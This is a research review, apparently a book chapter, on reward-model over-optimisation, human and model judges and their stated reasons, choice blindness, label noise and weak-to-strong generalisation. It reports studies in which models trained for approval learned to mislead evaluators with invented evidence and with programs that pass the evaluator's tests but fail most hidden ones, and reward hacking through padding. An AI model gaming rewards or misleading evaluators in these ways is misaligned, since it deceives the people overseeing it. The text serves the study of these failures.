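A reward model that is right about most answers can still be unreliable for picking the best one. *Over-optimisation* is training against a reward model past the point where higher scores mean better outputs. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then searched increasingly hard for answers that a smaller model scored highly. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell.

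One way to search is *best-of-N* selection. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which answers people see without retraining the policy, and the size of the change has an exact formula. If an answer outscores a share u of everything the policy might write, selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to appear. At N = 64, the highest-scoring answer becomes 64 times as likely, and an answer of middling score practically disappears. Taking the logarithm of this factor and averaging it over the answers that win gives

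distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

This distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the original policy. It measures how much more likely the new answers are than they were before, in units called nats. It is 0 at N = 1, 3.17 nats at N = 64, and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. At 3.17 nats, the selected answers have typically become about 24 times as likely.

Gao and colleagues found that the true improvement under best-of-N followed a simple curve. With d as the square root of the distance,

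improvement = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The improvement peaks when d is α/2β and falls back to zero when d is twice that, which is four times the distance in nats. If the peak came at N = 64, the whole gain would be gone at about N = 900,000. Best-of-N therefore over-optimises slowly. Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake, because each update starts where the last one stopped, and its distance grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. It also needed more distance to achieve the same improvement, so the two methods' distances aren't directly comparable.

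Random error in the scores explains part of this. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. But this kind of noise can't make quality fall as scores rise, and Gao and colleagues point out that something else must cause the decline. A shortcut, such as a reward model adding points for length, could cause it. A light search would then find answers that are both accurate and fairly long, whereas a heavy search would find very long answers that gain more points from padding than they lose for errors.

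Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers such methods, including direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, and reports a similar rise and fall. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but it didn't reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that a policy prevented from exploiting length can exploit something else.

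### How far the policy may move

The common safeguard is to limit how far training moves the policy from the original, usually with a penalty on that distance. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far but did not improve its answers at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

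A developer then needs to know how far is too far, which depends on how many verdicts the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as an attempt to pick the best answer from a random collection. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can support only a limited improvement, however cleverly a developer uses them. Aouad and colleagues prove that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

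√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the distance the policy may move. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller allowance, the developer wastes some of what the verdicts could support. With a larger one, the policy risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The formula is discouraging for anyone who relies on a single expert, because going from 2,000 comparisons to 20,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 14%, leaving aside how well verdicts on one prompt carry over to others. The first few thousand comparisons matter more. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance,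 though some of their other results conflicted with this threshold, and the research-ideas reward models later learned a good deal from 2,000 marks.

### Fresh verdicts during training

A reward model learns from the original policy's answers, then has to score answers from a policy that has changed. Developers can collect new verdicts on the changed policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each round used verdicts on 1,000 instructions, again given by a larger reward model.

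Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. The reward model did much better when trained on the verdicts from every round than on a sample of them or only the latest. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from an early mistake. Restarting from the original policy each round was safer but limited how much the policy could improve.

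Judging the policy's latest answers is probably the best use of an expert's limited time, because it can expose mistakes that verdicts on earlier answers could not. But the simulated judge in these experiments was right by definition. If a human judge is wrong about the new answers, the reward model will learn the same mistake.

### Judges who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked evaluators whether the outputs were correct. Only the researchers knew the right answers. The people judging answers about passages included teachers, writers and editors, and had three minutes for each answer. Those judging programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could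 write and run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on answers and arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. On the passages, evaluators also became more likely to say they were completely certain of wrong answers, though the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting doubt. They hadn't become careless, since the program evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

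The reward model in the first row was trained on verdicts from evaluators who had no time limit, so careful verdicts weren't enough to prevent the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

The trained models' wrong answers came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's version failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

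Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition suggests why experience may not help much here. Training for approval removes the cues that experts have learned to rely on, such as a contradiction or a clumsy loop, but leaves the mistakes. However, Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability. The models they trained had about seven billion parameters each and were far weaker than current ones.

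### How far expertise protects a judge

Current systems are persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the language models moved it by 4.6 points more. After coaching, the debaters still trailed by about 4 points. They drew level only when the researchers made the language models write as briefly and slowly as a person.

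The experts in this study tried to persuade members of the public who took part online, so the results don't show how easily a language model could mislead an expert judge. The nearest evidence compares participants who knew more about the issue beforehand with those who knew less. The language models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 points among the better informed, so knowledge seems to give some protection, but not much. However, neither group consisted of experts, and the figures measure the lead over human persuaders, not how far opinions moved in total.

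Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

A tax lawyer would catch false claims about tax that these participants missed. But the language models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Spending one minute checking each claim would take over half an hour, while a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the messages, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A developer might protect expert judges by limiting the length of what they judge and giving them time to check it. That is an inference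 from a study of political opinions, which have no answer key, and it needs to be tested with experts judging work in their own field.

### What a bare verdict conceals

A bare verdict for answer B does not show whether the editor chose it for its accuracy or its length, so a reward model that relied on length is still scored as correct for agreeing. Approval also does not show whether the expert was right or misled. A developer who sees approval rise during training therefore has reason to think the system is improving. Reading a few examples may not reveal the problem because, as Wen and colleagues note, the same arguments can mislead developers too.

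Wen and colleagues could detect the errors because their tasks had known answers. They learned how the errors got through partly because evaluators also wrote comments. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer that came with invented figures, writing that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Without that comment, the researchers would have known that the evaluator was wrong, but not that the statistics were the reason. Research ideas and paragraphs of prose have no answer key, so a developer who received only a bare approval might not even learn that the evaluator was wrong.

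## Does it help to ask experts for their reasons?

In several recent experiments, reward models were better at judging new answers when they were trained on people's reasons as well as their verdicts. But people often misreport why they chose something, and thinking about reasons can change the choice itself. Whether a developer should ask for reasons depends largely on how the developer will use them.

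A *rationale* is the set of reasons a judge gives for one verdict. It differs from a rubric, which someone writes before seeing the case.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write an assessment before they choose, but the usual training rewards only the choice. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such assessments include what the human judges found.

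They started from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which expert annotators compared chatbot replies and explained their choices in their own words. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, split each explanation into single points and dropped repetitions and vague remarks. Each model under test then listed five reasons, most important first, before choosing a reply. Another language model matched these reasons with the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" couldn't count several times. The score, which Wang and colleagues call *rationale consistency*, is the average over all cases of

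human points that the model recovers / all the human points

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. The annotator preferred reply B, noting that reply A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the annotator's four points (75%), leaving out only the hashtags. The reasons o3-mini gave covered none of them. It praised B's emojis, clear labels and heading, which described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but it didn't check their length.

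Across the whole test, o3-mini chose about as accurately as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. A developer who looked only at the choices would have missed this difference and rated the two models equal. Wang and colleagues call a right choice made for a wrong reason "deceptive alignment", though the term usually refers to a system that hides its aims from its developers.

The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well one human would recover another's points, because two editors may reject the same draft for different good reasons. A model that found every fault one editor saw could then score badly against the other.

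### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues next trained two language models as judges, with a reward that multiplies two numbers:

reward = (1 if the choice is right, 0 if it is wrong) × (score for the reasons)

The score for the reasons is higher when the ones that match the annotator's points come early in the list. For each matching reason, the program calculates the fraction of reasons up to and including that one that match. It then adds these fractions and divides the total by the number of points the annotator made. Suppose the annotator made four points and the model lists five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match. The fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the score is 2.75/4, or 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, the score would be 0.36. If the model makes the wrong choice, it scores zero regardless of its reasons.

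For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the same way with a reward for the choice alone.

| Test | Reward for the choice alone | Reward for choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (hard questions of knowledge and reasoning), smaller model | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, larger model | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and differences of style), smaller model | 83.6% | 86.7% |
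| RM-Bench, larger model | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Creative writing by a policy trained with the larger model | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Human points recovered on HelpSteer3 | 21.1% | 37.2% |

Before any of this training, the model recovered 25.1% of the human points on HelpSteer3. Rewarding the choice alone therefore made its reasons worse, although during training the versions with and without the reward for reasons matched the annotators' choices about equally often. When only the choice was rewarded, the share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the reward for reasons, they almost disappeared.

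Some of the gains may not carry over to other fields. On a separate set of creative-writing cases with different annotators, the reward for reasons raised the share of human points recovered only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model's final choices stopped following from them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this problem affects judges more than solvers of mathematical problems. Bad reasoning about a hard mathematical problem rarely leads to the right number, but a judge with two options can guess right half the time. In 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, chose correctly, its assessment didn't match the human judge's. For one small reward model, the figure was 44%.

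They also tested whether a language model could spot a bad assessment without help. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the assessment directly, and 92% when it compared the assessment with the human judge's main points. The cheaper GPT-5 mini was right 49% and 86% of the time. The sample is small, but the human reasons seem to have added something the models could not supply themselves.

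Adding a bonus for matching the human reasons improved a small reward model on all seven tests, raising its average score by about 1.9 percentage points, from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) The researchers also trained one policy with this reward model and another with a reward model trained only on choices. Four language models judged the answers and preferred the first policy's by 52% to 39% on average. The lead ranged from 23 points with one judge to under 6 with two others.

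Written reasons are expensive, so these researchers also trained another model to predict how well an assessment would match human reasons for pairs that had none. In one test, this worked about as well as having human reasons for every pair, as long as they kept updating that model while training the judge. A developer might therefore need experts to explain only some of their verdicts.

### When explanations made a judge worse

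An earlier experiment by a different team had the opposite result. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected justifications along with the verdicts. They trained one model to write the annotator's justification and then choose, and another to give only the choice. The model trained on justifications scored 88.1% on a general test of reward models, and the other scored 90.0%.

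Most of the loss came from mathematics and code, where the model scored 84.9% with justifications and 90.9% without them. The justifications helped slightly (82.2% against 80.0%) in the part of the test closest to the training data, which involves telling good chatbot replies from very good ones. The researchers suspect that a model can work out by itself why one reply is better, and do so more effectively than by following human explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, all in free-form text, and that more structured reasons might give a different result.

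How the reasons are used in training may matter as much as their format. The Nvidia model learned to reproduce the annotators' justifications word for word. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote their own reasons and were rewarded for making the same points as the human-written ones. A model trained that way can keep whatever method of checking works for it instead of copying an annotator's phrasing or habits. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

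Reasons written by a language model can help too. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told a language model which of two answers was preferred and asked it to explain why. They then trained a policy by direct preference optimisation, with an extra term that rewards the policy for producing the explanation. On one dataset, the policy needed about 3,000 pairs to beat its starting model 60% of the time, compared with about 9,000 pairs without explanations.

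The explanations had to fit the answers. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each described a different pair, the policy trained on them lost 99% of its comparisons with the policy trained on the originals. A policy trained on explanations rewritten to mean the opposite lost 87%.

A judge that writes reasons may also be harder to mislead with superficial patterns. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) rewrote mathematical answers in the training data so that good ones tended to be padded or to have a particular format. They then tested judges on answers with the opposite pattern. When the planted pattern affected more than a fifth to a third of the training data, a judge that wrote reasons did clearly better than the same judge without them. The two did about equally well on ordinary answers.

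But as this judge became more accurate, its reasons matched its choices less well. In one example, it correctly chose a solution with the answer 475 metres over one with the answer 700 metres. Yet in its reasons, it described the wrong solution as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the arithmetic error. GPT-4o, which graded the reasons, still rated them more correct on average as training went on. A judge's reasons can therefore improve as comments on the answers while becoming a worse guide to how the judge chose.

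### People who misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences they thought they had noticed.

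Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a choice are judging what would plausibly cause such a choice. They can still be right, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one. But an outsider who saw the same situation might guess equally well, so the explanation is weaker evidence than it seems. Lord Mansfield advised the governor to keep his reasons to himself on much the same grounds.

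Other psychologists thought this was overstated. According to *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), the review was selective, and the experiments did not rule out *demand characteristics*, the hints that lead participants to say what they think an experimenter expects. The dispute led some researchers to ask the more useful question of when people can report their reasons accurately.

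In 1991 Wilson and another psychologist, Jonathan Schooler, reported that giving reasons can also change people's preferences. They asked students to rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than students who only rated them. Perhaps the first group gave weight to whatever was easy to describe. The students were not experts, but experts may have the same trouble, since the dermatologists diagnosed less well after reading a list of visible features.

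### Explaining a choice that somebody else switched

Psychologists have also tested people's reasons by secretly switching their choices. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter handed them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*.

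In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test on the kind of work that produces training data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the reply the person had rejected.

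Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 switches. In one case, a participant had picked a reply that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Most participants did not do this. Wu used language models to identify which reply each justification described, then checked the models' classifications by hand.

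| What the participant wrote | Number of switches |
|---|---|
| Said that the reply was not the one they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had actually chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Wrote something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

In 62% of the 111 unnoticed switches with a traceable justification, the justification drew on the participant's original choice. Wu treats these as signs of memory without awareness, but some of these participants may have remembered their reasons and not reread the page. Either way, they still had their original reasons after the switch, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many people invent their reasons.

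An unnoticed switch also doesn't show that the first choice was wrong. In ordinary data collection nobody switches the replies, and the developer records the first choice. To find out whether such choices are unstable, Wu would have had to ask people to judge the same pairs again. The participants' choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, so many pairs were probably close, and people may easily miss a switch between similar replies. The participants were crowdworkers rather than experts. A psychiatrist who had just failed a reply for recommending a dangerous dose would probably notice if the next page showed it as the better one, though nobody has tested this.

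### Whether language models remember their choices

Wu tried a similar switch on 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two replies and explained its choice. Wu then calmly thanked it for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The models could see their earlier explanations, which made the mistake easier to spot. When Wu had them make their initial choice without explaining it, four models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught the mistake almost every time, possibly by rereading the two replies.

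Mild pressure had a much larger effect. In another version, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Of the 13 models that Wu tested properly this way, the median one switched to the other reply 91% of the time. A developer who replaces human judges with language models therefore has to keep any hint of the preferred answer out of the conversation.

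### What reversed labels do to a reward model

If people's verdicts are less stable than they seem, some labels will be reversed. To measure the damage this could do, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a set of about 160,000 public comparisons, then trained two reward models on the set, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies for the small model. For the larger model, it took about 33%. The share of pairs in the right order hardly changed. For the small model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitored only this accuracy figure would probably not have noticed that the gap had shrunk.

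The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of the difference. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.2 between their scores. If somebody reverses 19% of the labels, A wins only 75% of the recorded comparisons and the gap halves to 1.1, though A still scores higher. For weak preferences, the formula predicts that reversing 25% of the labels halves the gap, and this percentage lies between Wu's two figures. A smaller gap is therefore partly the correct response to less reliable labels. However, a policy trained on smaller gaps will learn less from them if the penalty for drifting from the original policy stays the same.

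Reversing labels did more harm on close cases, where experts also disagree most, than on clear ones. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs. When these were the pairs that an undamaged model scored furthest apart, the small reward model later ordered 23% of test pairs differently from its undamaged version. When they were the pairs scored closest together, it ordered 40% differently, almost as many as the 44% that resulted from reversing half of all labels at random.

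Finally, Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and scored the picks with the undamaged model. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and vanished at 50%, when the labels carried no information. The model trained on those labels still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of replies grew. Its scores partly followed reply length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

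The experiments show that a developer can have a great many wrong labels without seeing much change in accuracy. Wu suggests that choice blindness could bring real data close to these levels of damage, but the experiments don't establish that, because the first one didn't measure how many labels are wrong.

### A false report can still be a true observation

A judge who says "I chose B because A was too long" is making a claim about why they chose B and also implying that A was too long. Separating these two claims resolves much of the apparent conflict between the evidence that people misreport their reasons and the evidence that reasons improve reward models.

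Choice blindness casts doubt on whether judges' stated reasons explain their choices, but training uses the information those reasons give about the answers. The first advertisement in reply A is 119 characters long, whether the annotator counted the characters before choosing B or disliked the hashtags at once and counted later. Either way, a reward model that learns to count characters has learned something useful. The explanations that Just and colleagues used could not have been honest reports of anyone's thinking, because a language model wrote them after seeing the verdict. They still helped, as long as they described the right pair of answers.

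A stated reason also shows how the annotator interpreted the request, which a verdict alone may not. The user asked for a "count limit" of 100 without saying what to count. If the limit meant words, reply A broke no rule. The annotator's reason lets a developer see that the verdict depends partly on how one reads the request.

Even after this separation, a specific reason can be false about the answer, like the praise for the "accurate" reply about Lucifer. One evaluator in the experiments by Wen and colleagues said they had approved a wrong answer because of its statistics, which were invented. A model rewarded for matching that reason would learn to approve answers because of similar statistics. The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* would remove many of the reasons Wu collected, because they are vague, but it treats specific reasons as correct, so somebody still has to check them.

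Experts can also give reasons that are true but didn't drive their judgement. Suppose an editor prefers drafts with a good rhythm, but explains each rejection by listing real spelling mistakes, because these are easy to point to. A reward model trained only on the editor's choices might learn some of the preference for rhythm, but one also rewarded for matching the reasons will be pushed towards spelling. Asking for reasons could therefore lose the judgement that the editor can't put into words, which was the main reason for using verdicts.

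A developer can test whether an editor rejected a draft for its spelling by correcting the spelling and asking the editor to judge the draft again. If the editor still rejects it, the spelling wasn't the reason, or wasn't the only one. The developer can also compare a stated reason with the judge's other verdicts. Psychiatrist C, for example, gave low marks on boundaries, which supported the explanation C gave in the interview.

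### Before or after the verdict

Asking for reasons before a verdict can make a judge more careful. An annotator who has to list the faults in two replies must at least read both, and may notice an error they would have missed at a glance. But the judge may then base the verdict on whatever they managed to put into words, as apparently happened in the jam study. That could make the verdict worse when an expert's skill is mostly recognition.

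Asking experts for their reasons after they have given a verdict does not change that verdict, but it gives them a position to defend. Psychologists broadly agree that when people describe their own thinking after a task, they forget and invent a good deal. Asking for reasons can also affect later verdicts. Wu cites experiments in which people chose a face, accepted a different one as their choice after a switch, and went on to prefer that second face when they chose again. Explaining a choice may therefore strengthen a preference that was weak or even absent.

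A developer could record an expert's verdict, then ask for reasons and let the expert change the verdict, keeping both versions. Asking for reasons improves the expert's judgement if the changes mostly correct mistakes that someone else can confirm, and harms it if experts move away from verdicts that later prove right. Whether reasons should come before or after the verdict also depends on the task. A psychiatrist checking a reply for a dangerous dose loses little by looking for one before deciding, while an editor comparing two openings may do better to choose first.

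### Checking a judge and training a model

Reasons used only to check an expert's judgement need to contain something another person can look up, but they don't need to be complete or sincere. If an expert fails a reply because it gives the wrong dose, a pharmacist can check the dose, and the developer discards the verdict if the expert is wrong. A few dozen explained verdicts may be enough to find a recurring mistake.

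Reasons can also reveal labels that are the wrong way round. One sentence of explanation with each rating would have shown what psychiatrist C's ambiguous harm scores meant. According to Wu, a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings, went unnoticed for months after the collection's release. Correcting the error changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

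Training needs far more reasons than anyone can check by hand, so their errors end up in the model. Rewarding a model for the right reasons also doesn't guarantee that it uses them. The multiplied reward is highest when the choice and the reasons are both right, but a model could make the choice one way and compose the reasons separately, as people apparently do. Plato's demand that skilled people give an account of what they do has the same weakness if they can give a fluent account without drawing on the skill. Changing the feature that a model cites and seeing whether its choice changes would be a better test than reading its explanation.

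Reasons help training most when they contain information the model would otherwise never receive. In the research-ideas project, the reward models never received the background papers. If a researcher had explained a low mark with "the third paper already did this", the developers could have given the reward models the papers or left that mark out of the data on taste.

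## Can the system become better than its judges?

A system trained on an expert's verdicts can judge more accurately than the expert if the expert's mistakes are mostly random. Mistakes that follow a pattern are much harder to avoid, because the system can learn the pattern. Some researchers therefore want to train systems on the results of actions instead of on verdicts, but this creates other problems.

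### A formula that beats the psychologist it copies

Psychologists found the first evidence that a system can become better than its judges long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Goldberg took the patients' recorded diagnoses as the right answers.

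For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, this formula predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist's own ratings did.

The improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. But each formula was built from only the scores and the psychologist's own ratings. Formulas fitted to only 86 patients still beat their psychologists on the other 775 in 72% of comparisons.

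*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found the same pattern in 259 judgement tasks from five decades of research. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.64 for formulas fitted to those judgements. The 0.64 is an estimate from the same cases used to fit the formulas, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can provide a real test.

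### Why the formula wins

Goldberg explains the result with an equation that psychologists had developed in the 1960s:

judge's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and S is how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge's judgements. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures whether the judge's departures from their formula tend to be in the right direction. The accuracy of the judge's formula is G × E, because applying it exactly leaves no departures.

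For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and E was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was 0.31. S was 0.77, so departing from the formula lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. But some departures responded to valid patterns that a weighted sum can't represent, and these raised it by about 0.05. The formula was therefore slightly more accurate than the psychologist. This is striking because clinicians of the time believed that telling psychosis from neurosis with the MMPI depended on complicated patterns among the scores.

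*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that in many such tasks, weighted sums often predict well even with equal or random weights, as long as each weight has the right sign. The formula's success therefore doesn't prove that it has captured a judge's sense of how much each score matters. The expert's main contribution may be knowing which features to look at and whether each is a good or bad sign.

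A formula has less advantage over a judge who has information the formula lacks. Karelaia and Hogarth found a smaller advantage in tasks where people had to find and assess the evidence themselves than in tasks where the researchers supplied it as numbers. For example, a doctor may respond to a patient's pallor that nobody writes down, and a formula fitted to the written record can't use it. The advantage was also smaller when the judges had more expertise, partly because experts applied their own standards more consistently.

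Averaging several judges' ratings can remove inconsistency, as a formula does. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient, whereas a formula, once fitted, takes no more of their time.

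### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Suppose an editor compares pairs of answers and picks the worse one 25% of the time, at random. If the editor judged the same pair many times, with independent errors, the majority verdict would be very reliable.

| Verdicts on the pair | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 15 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.3% |

Few editors would agree to judge the same pair 25 times, but a reward model gets a comparable benefit by pooling verdicts on similar pairs. With enough data, the reward model will put the better answer first every time, even though the editor did so only three times in four.

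A developer who tests the reward model on the same editor's verdicts could overlook this success, because the model will seem to be only 75% accurate. To see its real accuracy, the developer would have to compare its judgements with something other than those verdicts, such as the recorded diagnoses that Goldberg had.

Now suppose that a second editor makes no random mistakes but always marks down answers of less than 100 words. In 25% of pairs, the better answer is below this length and the other isn't, so this editor is also wrong 25% of the time. The editor will give the same wrong verdict each time they judge those pairs, so taking the majority of 25 verdicts doesn't correct it. A reward model trained on a few dozen pairs might not learn the rule about length, but one trained on 100,000 pairs will learn it precisely, and more data will only reinforce the error.

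Psychologists recognised this limit early. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a formula fitted to their judgements will reproduce it.

### Strong students with weak teachers

A formula with 11 weights can do little more than smooth out its judge's inconsistency. A language model has already learned much more before it sees the judge's labels, so flawed labels might be enough to draw out an ability it already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small language models as stand-ins for human judges.

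They first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct answers. They reported how much of the gap the student closed:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

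If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the larger model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, and over 40% with some teachers nearer the student's size |
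| Predicting people's choices between ChatGPT replies | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. But the results were worst when the task was to predict people's choices, which is what reward models are trained to do. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for systems far more capable than people.

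On the language questions, the results improved when the loss included a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help everywhere, and it can only help if the student's own prediction is better than the teacher's label.

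Too much training can undo the benefit. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every label once, because it had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

The type of mistake made a large difference, as it did with the two editors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues reversed labels at random, and the students became much more accurate than the labels they had trained on. When the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, it barely improved on the teacher, although the labels were as accurate as the random ones. The researchers also reversed the labels on the longest examples, and the students learned this error much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes.

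In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's opinion to every question, so it was trivial to copy. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

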